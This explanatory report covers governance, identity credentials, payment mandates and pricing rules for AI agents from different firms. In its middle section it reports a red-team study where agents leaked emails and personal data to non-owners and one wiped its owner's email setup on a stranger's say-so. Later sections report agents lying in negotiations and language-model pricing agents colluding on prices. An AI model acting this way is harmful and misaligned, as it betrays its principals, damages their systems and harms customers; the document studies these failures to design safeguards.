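Large systems of agents can belong entirely to one organisation. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, while people remain responsible for the final analysis. The bank has many more handoffs to get right than the insurer, but it can change every agent in the chain. When the insurer's service agent meets a customer's agent, the insurer can change only one of the two agents.

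An agent's autonomy doesn't determine who can enforce a rule either. A company can stop a coding agent that runs inside it, even if the agent plans its own work for hours. But a service agent that follows a strict script may spend all day answering agents that its owner has no power over. The script limits the harm those agents can do through the service agent, but it gives the owner no control over them.

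A firm should be more careful when a task has higher stakes. In an IMDA case study, the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. For about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, its agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30 percent, including failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes.

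Dayos can enforce these limits because it governs the agent. If a client's agent began filing the requests, a password reset would be no more dangerous in itself, but Dayos could not correct that agent if it filed the same request a thousand times. Dayos would have to block the agent or reach an agreement with the client.

IMDA's own list of risk factors combines the two questions. Most of the factors, such as access to sensitive data and the complexity of the task, concern how likely or how serious a failure is. One factor, whether an outside party provides or operates the agent, also affects how much the deployer can see and control. A deployer that adds all the factors into one score could learn that a system is risky without learning that an outside party controls half of the remedies.

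### Conditions that raise the need for shared rules

Agents of different firms can also interact without causing harm. If the repair firm's agent only looks up the insurer's opening hours, the two firms have nothing to negotiate. Shared rules become worthwhile when other conditions are present.

Divergent interests are the most obvious of these. The insurer and the repair firm both want the car fixed, but they disagree about the price, and each agent works for one side. Reid and colleagues call this a mixed-motive situation, because the parties gain from cooperating but compete over how to divide the gain. Within one firm, a manager can decide which goal comes first, but two firms need to agree on limits to what their agents may do to get a better deal.

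Organisations can need shared rules even when their interests match. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud. They all wanted to catch the same criminals, but they shared patterns of fraud without sharing their customers' data. A bank can't take back customer data on its own once it has sent it to another bank.

Other actions are just as hard to reverse once they cross between firms. The insurer can correct an entry in its own database, but if the repair firm has already ordered the door, undoing that takes the firm's cooperation, a term in the contract or a court, all of which are slower than the agents. Irreversibility probably deserves more weight than any other condition, because when either side can undo a mistake, there is time to resolve any other problems.

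Firms also can't see into one another's systems. The insurer's records contain its own agent's reasoning and the messages it received, but the rest of the record is in the repair firm's logs. This lack of access also limits testing. IMDA points out that a firm finds it harder to anticipate outcomes across organisations when it has no inside access to the other systems. Without an agreement to share records or test together, the insurer has to guess how the repair firm's agent works.

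Agents that share resources need rules even if they never exchange messages. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that compare prices in a market such as insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it at once. The insurer responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest company, which then raises its price too. No customer in this example has acted unreasonably, and no contract between one insurer and one customer would stop the cycle.

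Speed makes each of these conditions worse. Two agents could settle hundreds of repair quotes before a claims manager had read the first ten. If the manager then finds a mistake, pausing the insurer's agent prevents new orders but does not stop parts already on their way. Firms whose agents act faster than people can review their actions therefore need to agree on delays or cancellation periods in advance.

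### Borderline cases

Two departments of one firm belong in the single-organisation setting if somebody can change or stop both departments' agents and would actually do it. In an example from IMDA, a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. If one executive can tell both departments which goal comes first, the firm can settle the conflict internally. But Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, including a division or a team, so two departments that each control their own agents, and that no one in practice overrules, are closer to the shared-framework setting. A firm with nobody who can overrule both departments can solve the problem more easily than most organisations, by appointing someone.

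An agent hired from a vendor is harder to classify. Reid and colleagues count the firm and the vendor as joint deployers, so hiring the agent doesn't by itself take the firm out of the single-organisation setting. This makes sense if the insurer sets the agent's task and permissions and can have it stopped, even though the vendor runs the software. It makes less sense if the vendor can change the agent's behaviour without warning and the insurer finds out from its customers. The insurer would still have to answer for the agent, but would depend on the vendor for much of its control over it.

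Suppose the same vendor also supplies the repair firm. The insurer and the repair firm now use agents of the same design, and the vendor may be able to switch off both. That control doesn't make this a single-organisation setting, because neither customer has asked the vendor to decide how they should treat each other. The contract between the two firms still has to settle that. The vendor could operate a shared framework if both customers accepted it in that role, though they might first want to know which of them pays it more, since it could favour that customer.

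Whether a setting counts as open depends little on whether strangers can take part. Anyone may offer code to an open-source project such as OpenClaw, and many contributors use agents to write it. Reid and colleagues place such projects in the shared-framework setting even though anyone can contribute, because contributors work under a common licence and a contribution agreement, and maintainers review what they submit.

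### The case for waiting

A sceptic could accept these distinctions and still advise the insurer to wait. Planned connections between firms' agents are rare. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* found in its interviews that organisations currently use agents mainly for structured tasks where they can check the outcome and errors are limited or reversible. Shared rules matter least for such tasks. IMDA says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems bring different kinds of risk. Rules written now might address the wrong problems and burden firms that use agents only for simple tasks, such as answering questions about opening hours.

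This is a good argument against elaborate rules for connections that don't exist yet. It is a weaker reason to ignore agents that come from outside, because an organisation's own caution doesn't stop its customers from using agents. The connections may also become more common. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on protocols that let agents communicate. *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, from Gradient Institute, the research organisation behind the Australian framework, goes further and predicts that different parties' agents "will almost certainly encounter each other". Gradient Institute has some interest in expecting these encounters, because it has just published a guide to them, but the insurer would face the problem even if only a few of its customers had personal agents.

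Reid and colleagues also argue that identity systems, emergency stops and monitoring are cheaper to build while the open setting is still forming, and could become impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on it. They give no cost figures, and one of their own examples shows that good infrastructure can succeed late if it is free and easy to use. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections, began in 2015, about two decades after such connections appeared, and still became nearly universal. However, much of the web went without encryption in the meantime.

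**The insurer may not need an agent.** A fixed workflow follows steps that a person set in advance, even if it uses a language model for some of them. Reid and colleagues advise firms to consider a fixed workflow before an agent, and IMDA also says that fixed workflows suit some uses better. An online form that accepts a policy number, a date and three photographs gives another agent very little to exploit, so where a form is enough, using one is better than writing shared rules for agents.

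But a form replaces only the insurer's agent. After a hailstorm, thousands of customers' agents could still submit claims within minutes and compete for the same repair appointments. The form also can't handle the unusual claims and untidy documents that led the insurer to consider an agent. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits make a system easier to approve but leave fewer uses for it.

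**Ordinary contracts may be enough.** The insurer and the repair firm already had a contract before they used agents, and adding a page of definitions might cover most of what could go wrong. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since a contract that defines what the firms' agents may do is already a shared framework. Such a contract is probably the right framework for two firms that know each other and can correct mistakes later.

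However, a contract can't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to it, and a contract between two parties can't control what many parties do together. Even if each of the ten furniture makers had had a well-written contract with every mill, their agents would still have reserved all the oak. Contracts also work mainly by compensating people after a loss, which is little help if what was lost is a customer's medical history.

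When to adopt each measure depends on what it requires. The insurer can find out now which of its agents outsiders can reach, restrict what those agents may do, and add terms about agents when its contracts come up for renewal. Joint testing and monitoring can wait until it plans to connect to a partner's agent. No single insurer can build public identity systems, and the case for building them early is that they will be hard to add later, which is plausible but unproven.

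### Questions for a deployer

A deployer can work through the following questions before releasing an agent, and again whenever it opens a new channel or a supplier changes how it works.

1. Would a fixed workflow do the job? If so, use one, and check whether other people's agents could still cause trouble by using it in large numbers.
2. Which agents could affect this one, or be affected by it? Include customers and suppliers who might use an agent without saying so, and agents that share a calendar, market or budget with it.
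3. For each pair, can one organisation change or stop both agents? If so, name the person who will do it and write internal rules for how the agents work together.
4. If not, have both owners accepted rules that cover agents, and can someone enforce them? If the rules were written for people, revise them before connecting the agents.
5. If there are no such rules, what is the worst thing an unknown agent could get this one to do? Reduce its permissions until the firm could live with that outcome, or don't deploy it.
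6. Do the parties' interests conflict, and could the agents do something irreversible before a person notices? The more often the answer is yes, the stricter the limits should be and the more steps should wait for human approval.

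## Identity and authority: whose agent it is and what it may do

A timber mill can't hold an agent to shared rules if it doesn't know which firm the agent acts for or whether that firm allowed it to place the order. Agent protocols leave both matters to the organisations that use them. Those organisations usually rely on a credential, a digital statement that one party signs with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check. A credential can confirm some facts about an agent very reliably, but people often expect it to confirm others as well.

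### Four questions about an agent

Suppose an agent asks a mill for $4,500 worth of oak boards. To identify the agent, the mill must establish which software sent the request and which copy of it, since the same software can run in many copies. The agent can prove its identity by signing the request with a key that no other agent holds.

The mill also wants to know whom the agent acts for. The agent's own claim to work for the furniture maker is weak evidence, so the furniture maker, as the principal, has to confirm it. It could, for example, sign a statement that contains the agent's public key.

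Even then, the agent may lack the authority to buy anything. The furniture maker might own another agent that answers customers' emails and is not allowed to order timber. The mill needs evidence that this agent is allowed to buy oak, up to a certain amount and until a certain date.

It is harder to establish whether the agent is trustworthy. A signature cannot prove that the agent will order what its owner needs, keep to what it agrees and not try to trick the mill's own agent. For that, the mill has to rely on past dealings, test results or a deposit.

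An agent can also have authority without an identity, much as a shop accepts a gift card from whoever holds it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that the keys and tokens developers commonly give to agents do not prove identity, so anyone who obtains one can use it.

Sharing a password, as the insurer's customer did, is worse because it completely hides the agent's involvement and lets the agent do everything the customer can. NIST describes password sharing as common and recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them.

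*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) instead divides the subject into intent, identity, evidence and policy. This division is a useful reminder that someone still has to decide what to do after checking the evidence. For example, two mills could verify the same order from the same agent, and one could reasonably refuse it.

### How authority passes from a person to another firm's agent

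The chain of delegation starts with a person who has authority to give. If the furniture maker's purchasing manager may spend up to $10,000, an agent acting for the manager can't properly be authorised to spend more.

The manager can give the agent limited access through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let an app into an account. The manager logs in to the service that holds the account, sees what the agent is asking for and approves it. The service then issues a token, which sets out what the agent may do and usually expires after a set time. The agent presents the token with each request and never sees the password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, such as one purchase up to a fixed amount. Another, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to the agent's secret key, so a thief who copies only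 the token can't use it.

When the buying agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, it should issue a narrower credential instead of copying its own. The sub-agent might get a lower spending limit, less time and a shorter list of goods. It can do only what every grant above it allows. If the manager permits timber purchases up to $10,000 and the buying agent passes on permission to buy anything up to $20,000, the sub-agent can still buy only timber, up to $10,000. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, as one way to carry these limits along a chain of agents so that authority narrows with each delegation.

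A firm can deal with another firm's agent without delegating to it. When the furniture maker orders oak, it gives the mill's agent an order and the right to collect one payment. But when the furniture maker hires a haulier, the haulier's agent needs authority to collect the oak from the mill's yard. The mill must then accept confirmation from the furniture maker that the haulier may collect the oak, and from the haulier that the agent is its own.

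Each credential should also record who is acting for whom. If the haulier's agent presented the furniture maker's credential, the mill's records would show the furniture maker collecting its own oak. If the oak then disappeared, nobody could tell from those records who had taken it.

### A $10,000 budget and three agents

Suppose the manager gives the buying agent $10,000 to spend on timber and delivery. The buying agent keeps $1,000 for delivery and divides the rest between two sub-agents.

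| Who grants the authority | Who receives it | What it covers | Limit | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Buying agent | Timber and delivery | $10,000 | Friday, 17:00 |
| Buying agent | Boards agent | Oak boards | $6,000 | Today, 12:00 |
| Buying agent | Veneer agent | Oak veneer | $3,000 | Today, 12:00 |

At 9:30 the boards agent orders $4,500 worth of boards and sends the mill its own grant and the manager's. The mill's agent has to check the following:

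1. The boards agent signed the order with the key that appears in its grant.
2. The buying agent signed that grant, and the buying agent's key appears in the manager's grant.
3. The manager's grant carries a signature that the mill has good reason to accept as the furniture maker's.
4. Each grant stays within the one above it. Here, $6,000 is less than $10,000, boards are timber, and noon today comes before Friday.
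5. The order fits the narrowest grant.
6. Neither grant has expired, and nobody has revoked either of them.

The mill should do this with ordinary code rather than its language model, because a persuasive message can't change the result of comparing two numbers.

The order passes, and ten minutes later the boards agent orders another $4,500 worth from a second mill, which makes the same checks and gets the same results. The agent has now spent $9,000 against a limit of $6,000. Neither mill made a mistake, but the grants contain only the agent's limit, not what it has already spent, and neither mill could see the other's order.

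The sub-agents can also overspend together, even if each keeps to its own budget. If the buying agent had given each of them the full $10,000, both grants would pass the fourth check, because neither is larger than the one above it, but the two agents could spend $20,000 between them. To prevent this, the budgets must add up to no more than the total, as they do in the original division of $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000. But a mill that sees only one branch of the chain can't check the sum.

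Dividing the money in advance prevents the two sub-agents from spending the same dollars, but it doesn't stop one of them from using its own grant twice. To prevent that, someone has to keep a running total. A payment provider could set aside $4,500 when it approves the first order and refuse the second because only $1,500 remains. It would have to approve and subtract in a single step, or two orders that arrived together could both pass. The drawbacks are that one company sees all the furniture maker's purchases, and the furniture maker's agents can't buy anything while that company's service is down.

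Late revocation causes a similar loss. Suppose instead that the boards agent malfunctions and starts ordering $450 worth of boards every minute, each time from a different mill. The manager notices at 10:00, when the agent has spent $1,500, and revokes its grant. If the mills update their lists of revoked grants every 20 minutes, the agent could place another 20 orders, worth $9,000. If a payment provider tracks the agent's total spending against its limit, the orders stop after ten minutes, when the remaining $4,500 has been spent. If the grant expires at 10:04, the agent can place at most four more orders, worth $1,800, even if no mill learns of the revocation.

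Short expiry times are therefore a good backup, though an agent on a long task has to keep renewing its credentials. Mills could instead check every grant with a central service before accepting an order. But when the service doesn't answer, they would have to risk either refusing valid orders or accepting orders placed under revoked grants.

Revocation also has to reach every agent further down the chain. If the manager revokes the buying agent's grant but the mills check only the sub-agents' grants, both sub-agents can carry on buying. Revocation can't undo any cutting that a mill has already done.

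### Agents that obey the wrong person

An agent can stay within its authority and still misuse it. The mill's service agent, for example, can open every customer's account because it serves them all. If a furniture maker asks what discount a competitor gets and the agent looks it up, the agent has used its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The standard remedy is to carry out a request only if both the agent and the person asking have permission for it.

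Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found several cases of this in a live laboratory. In February 2026, they gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often targeting agents they did not own.

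One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, accused it of breaching privacy and said time was running out. The researcher then asked for a list of all emails since the day before, and Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects. When the researcher asked for the text, Ash handed over nine emails unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it along with bank and medical details when asked for the whole email. The researchers had invented all of this data for the test.

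The system did not make permission to read the owner's mail depend on who was asking, so the researcher who emptied Ash's mailbox did not need to pose as its owner. Better identification of the person asking would not have been enough to prevent this.

Asking for confirmation didn't help either. Another researcher, also not the owner, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later pressed Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. It asked for confirmation twice before going ahead, but both times it asked the researcher, who had no authority to approve the reset. The owner lost the local email set-up, while the email stayed on the mail provider's server.

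Other failures concerned identity and expiry. An agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end date, so a short request would use the owner's computer resources indefinitely.

The agents did refuse some requests. They would not hand over their configuration files, and one called Doug declined to arrange a meeting with its owner, though it revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

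Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Their set-up was also unusually permissive. The researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which says that its agents are not meant for several users and that strangers should not have direct access to their chat channels. They also gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

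A firm whose agent serves the public can't follow the advice to keep strangers out, so the study is relevant to it even if a sceptic could treat the results as a lesson in how not to install OpenClaw. The firm can give each conversation its own permissions, so that an agent talking to a stranger has no access to the owner's mailbox, however persuasive the stranger is. This is harder to arrange for an agent that handles the mailbox itself, because strangers' requests arrive in the emails it has to read.

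### Signed payment mandates

Proof of authority is most developed in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is now taking over its standardisation. AP2 represents a user's permission as a mandate, a signed record of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Older descriptions use the original names for these mandates, Intent and Cart Mandates.

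AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while its user is away. In outline, the buying agent for the oak purchase would draft the conditions, and the purchasing manager would approve them on a screen that no language model controls. This would produce an open checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and an open payment mandate, which covers the budget and the means of payment. Both would contain the agent's public key, so another agent couldn't use them.

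The mill then sends the agent a signed checkout with the exact boards and price. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate for that checkout. The closed mandates include a hash, a digital fingerprint of the checkout, so any later change to the boards or the price will show. The mill checks that the goods match the checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate, as does the payment network if there is one. AP2 requires them all to use ordinary code for these checks, even if they use agents for everything else.

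AP2 also has a rule meant to stop an agent from spending the same mandate twice. Once the agent has presented an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. The rule relies on the agent to follow it, even though AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the payment details is better placed to enforce the rule because it would see both attempts.

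The current version of AP2 does not cover the budget split between the boards agent and the veneer agent. The specification mentions that one shopping agent could pass mandates to another but leaves this out of scope. The manager could instead sign a separate mandate for each sub-agent, with limits of $6,000 and $3,000. That would keep the budgets separate, but the manager would have to approve every change to the split.

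If the furniture maker later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the manager approved and what each party saw, though who bears the loss depends on contracts and the law.

### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

No finished standard covers the whole chain from the purchasing manager to another firm's agent. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that their proposed controls depend on. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on are still maturing, and that users expect more from them than organisations have put in place.

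NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from the same month, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. The paper consists largely of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how organisations should handle delegation and revoke keys.

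Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The NIST centre that runs the project has published a summary of them, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

The project would begin with agents inside organisations, where their owners can see and control them. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage. Starting inside organisations is sensible, but the project will at first barely address the mill's problem of receiving an order from an agent it has never dealt with.

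Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that NIST's final guidance, published in September, covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidance applies to cloud systems generally, where agents are just one user of such tokens.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, disagree about whether agents need new protocols. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, applies OAuth and existing standards for identifying software to agents. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo argues that these tools already work at a very large scale and complains that new proposals for agent identity kept starting from first principles.

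IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a competing draft, argues for a new approach. Traditional software registers in advance with each service it will use, but an agent may discover during a task that it needs a service nobody planned for. It may also need new permission long after its user has left. Flanagan found two independent proposals called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation.

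The two sides are probably thinking of different cases. A firm that connects its own agents to its own systems can register them all beforehand, so existing standards should serve it well. The argument for a new protocol is stronger when an agent approaches an unfamiliar mill. Large-scale use of existing standards among known parties is weaker evidence that those standards will work in that case.

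### Privacy, cost and small developers

A chain of signed grants can reveal a lot about a buyer. If the mill learns that the boards agent is allowed to spend up to $6,000, it has less reason to offer the boards for $4,500. If the agent uses the same key with every seller, the sellers can also compare records and work out what its owner buys.

AP2 deals with part of this problem by separating the mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* puts the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment, while the mill gets the mandate for the goods. The agent must also show each party only the conditions that party needs to check. The separation gives less protection if the mill processes its own payments, which AP2 permits.

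Using a new key for each task would make it harder for sellers to track a buyer. But it would prevent an agent from building a good record under its own name, so the mill would have to judge the firm behind it. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be temporary or fixed. The answer may reasonably differ between a firm that buys oak every week and a person who buys medicine once.

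The difficulty of building identity checks is a harder objection to answer. *Agent identity standardisation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that identity protocols were already too complex for many developers to implement well, and that the needs of agents are making them more complex. A badly built check can be worse than none if it gives a mill false confidence.

One reply is that a small mill needn't build the checks itself, because AP2 lets any party hand its duties to a technology provider. The company that already processes the mill's card payments could also verify its mandates. Supporters of AP2 also argue that without a common protocol, a small merchant would have to pay for a separate connection to each large company's system. Both replies are fair, but small firms would still depend on a few providers, which could later raise their prices.

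Small developers of agents face a different obstacle, because sellers may accept only agents from companies they know. AP2 lets a party verify a mandate with either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. If sellers mostly use lists, a two-person start-up could follow every technical rule and still fail to make a sale. The AAuth draft would remove some paperwork by letting agents identify themselves without registering in advance, but sellers could still refuse agents they don't recognise. Sellers could help by accepting small orders from unfamiliar agents at first, which would limit their potential losses.

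### What a valid credential cannot show

A mandate can prove that an order meets the manager's conditions without proving that it is what the manager wanted. If the conditions are oak boards for less than $6,000, an order for boards of the wrong thickness will still meet them. AP2 lets a merchant who is unsure ask the user to confirm, but the mill has no reason to be unsure about an ordinary order.

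The manager's signature shows approval of the mandate, but the manager may have signed without reading it. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until a tired user accepts one.

A credential also does not show what is influencing the agent. If a dishonest mill hides instructions on its website and the buying agent follows them, the agent still signs the order with the same key. The key can also stay the same when a vendor replaces the model behind the agent, though the new model may behave quite differently.

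A credential, such as a signed agent card, also does not prove that its issuer is honest. If the mill and the furniture maker have no issuer they both accept, the mill may be unable to tell whether the furniture maker's signature is genuine.

Nor would valid credentials have prevented the oak shortage on the timber exchange, where every reservation was authorised.

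## Rules for dealings, prices and shared resources

Two firms whose agents can prove their identity and authority still have to agree on what an order means, what an agent may say to get a better price, how long either side has to cancel and how much of any shared resource each may use. Some of these rules protect the firms that adopt them, while others are much harder to enforce because they protect customers from those firms.

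### The agreement and the system that enforces it

The contractual and technical parts of a shared framework, which Reid and colleagues call the agreement layer and the infrastructure layer, do different jobs.

Suppose the timber exchange decides that no buyer may hold more than one reservation at a time. The agreement includes the rule and the penalty for getting around it. The exchange's software counts each buyer's reservations and rejects a second one, a check that requires no judgement.

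A rule that agents must bargain honestly can't work this way. If a mill's agent claims that another buyer is about to take the oak, the software can't check whether that buyer exists, so the message gets through. The agreement can still forbid the lie, and an arbitrator can investigate it later.

The software and the agreement can also come to differ. If the exchange's software rejects orders after 17:00 but the agreement doesn't mention a deadline, a firm that loses a sale has no agreed text to appeal to. The agreement should therefore include every automatic rule and specify who pays when the software gets one wrong.

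### One order, two meanings

Reid and colleagues give the example of an order that lists the item as coffee, the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July.

The message format required an item, a date and a number, and could have rejected an order missing any of them. But it didn't specify what unit the 18 referred to or whether the day or the month came first. Both agents record a successful order, so neither reports an error. If a crate holds 12 bags, the buyer gets nothing in March and 216 bags in July.

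A stricter format would fix this order by giving the unit its own field and starting every date with the year. But it wouldn't settle whether "delivery" means the day the coffee leaves the warehouse or the day it arrives. For that, the firms need a shared vocabulary, a list of terms that the agreement defines for both sides. No firm can define every word, so it makes sense to start with those that affect money, timing or anything irreversible, such as "authorised", which led the repair firm to order a new car door.

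Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents acknowledge the terms before they commit. This helps only if each agent states how it interprets the terms. If both repeat the record, they will confirm "18" and "03-07-2026" and still disagree about what those mean. If the supplier's agent replies that 216 bags will arrive on Friday 3 July 2026, ordinary code on the buyer's side can detect the difference.

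When a mistake still gets through, each firm can truthfully say that its agent followed the record, so the agreement needs to specify whose interpretation of the record applies. The firms can find many such problems with little effort by exchanging twenty dummy orders and comparing what each warehouse would have packed. They should do this before connecting the agents, because a supplier that profits from a misunderstanding has little reason to point it out.

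### Bluffing, conduct and the right to cancel

An agent can also mislead another even when the two understand each other perfectly. It might claim to have finished a job it hasn't, or exaggerate how urgently it needs something. Game theorists call such claims "cheap talk" because an agent gives up nothing by making them. An agent could also keep its word on small deals and break it on a large one. Reid and colleagues report that bad-faith bargaining has appeared in trading simulations, and warn that it can happen without the principal's knowledge. An agent told to get the best price may have no instructions about lying to suppliers.

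A standard of conduct has to distinguish secrecy from deceit. The agent buying boards for the furniture maker can reasonably keep its $6,000 limit to itself. But if it tells the mill that another seller has offered the same boards for $4,100 when no one has, it has lied about a fact. "I can't go above $4,000" is also false, but human buyers often say such things, and firms may disagree about whether to forbid it, so they should decide before their agents start bargaining.

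The agreement can require evidence for important claims. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without revealing its balance. An exchange can also keep a record of each agent's past conduct, but this only works if an agent can't escape a bad record by registering again under a new name.

Honest bargaining can still favour one side. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A rule against lying doesn't address that advantage, and most markets wouldn't treat it as misconduct.

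Cancellation periods reduce the harm from lies and mistakes. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its buying agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A waiting period before the deal takes effect would give someone a chance to notice the mistake.

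The cancellation period should end before the seller does something it can't undo. If the mill cuts boards to size at two in the afternoon on the day after an order, it loses little by letting buyers cancel until noon that day. The period must also include working hours, since a two-hour window that opens at midnight would close before staff could use it. But free cancellation is easy to abuse. A buying agent could order from three mills and cancel two of the orders just before noon, which would recreate the oak shortage. A small cancellation fee would discourage this, as would counting open orders towards the limit on reservations.

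### How matching prices can pay without an agreement

Sellers who collude gain at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to report it, unlike a firm that loses money to a lying agent. In explicit collusion, sellers communicate and agree on prices or on how to divide the market. They may communicate openly or hide their messages, for example in the exact size of their bids. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high without any agreement, because it expects the others to match any cut.

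Suppose two mills sell identical oak boards that cost them $10 each. Buyers want 100 boards over a ten-hour day. They buy from the cheaper mill and split their orders equally if the prices are the same. Both mills charge $15, so each sells 50 boards and makes a profit of $250 a day.

One mill's agent considers cutting its price to $14. If the other mill takes a day to react, the first mill sells all 100 boards and earns $400 that day, $150 more than before. Once the other mill matches the cut, each earns $200 a day, $50 less than before. The $150 gain is gone after three more days, and from then on the cut costs the first mill money.

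If the other mill's agent matches the price within an hour, the cut lowers the first mill's earnings even on the first day. The first mill sells ten boards in the first hour and earns $40, then sells five boards an hour for the remaining nine hours and earns another $180. Its total of $220 is less than the $250 it would have made by leaving the price alone.

Raising the price can be profitable for the same reason. A mill that raises its price from $15 to $16 sells nothing for an hour and loses the $25 it would have earned. If its rival follows, each mill earns $30 an hour instead of $25, and the first mill recovers its loss in five hours. If the rival stays at $15, the first mill can return to that price with little loss.

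Neither mill has promised anything, and an agent told only to maximise profit could learn all of this by trial and error. But the result depends on there being few agents, which must see each other's prices quickly and expect to keep competing. With ten mills at $15, each earns $50 a day. A mill that cuts to $14 and has the market to itself for a day earns $400, and afterwards loses only $10 a day. Those losses take 35 days to cancel out the $350 gain, so high prices are much harder to sustain with ten mills.

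### Evidence on pricing agents

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

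The result with the private channel is the clearer of the two. Identical prices don't prove collusion, because two mills that compete hard can both end up selling at $10.01. Judging collusion requires knowing how far prices stay above the competitive level, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't report how many times it ran the game.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured how much of a monopoly's extra profit AI sellers captured when they could not communicate. In each of 200 rounds, four sellers set their prices at the same time. Each unit cost 1.00. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.33, while one owner of all four firms would have charged 2.05. When Claude models ran all four firms, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit. Gemini models captured 72 percent and DeepSeek models 24 percent.

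GPT markets scored below zero, but customers did not benefit, because prices mostly rose so far above the monopoly level that buyers left and sellers' profits fell. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, so stronger models might behave differently.

A marketplace can't rely on a variety of models to keep prices down. Across all the mixtures, Lee found no significant difference in coordination from markets with a single model. Individual mixtures varied widely. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92 percent of the monopoly gain, more than either model did alone, while a market with one seller of each kind captured 2 percent.

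Older evidence from real markets involves pricing software that did not use language models. Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied changes in the stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. No public record listed the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how each one set prices. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

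Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in an earlier version of the paper that margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 percent, where both stations in a two-station area adopted the software, but didn't change where only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, and the stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. Margins didn't rise significantly at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition and didn't just predict demand.

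The estimated size of the effect changed as the research developed, but its direction stayed the same. A working paper listed under Assad put it at 28 percent. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), later gave almost 40 percent for areas with two or three stations, all of which had adopted the software. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software, and they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company.

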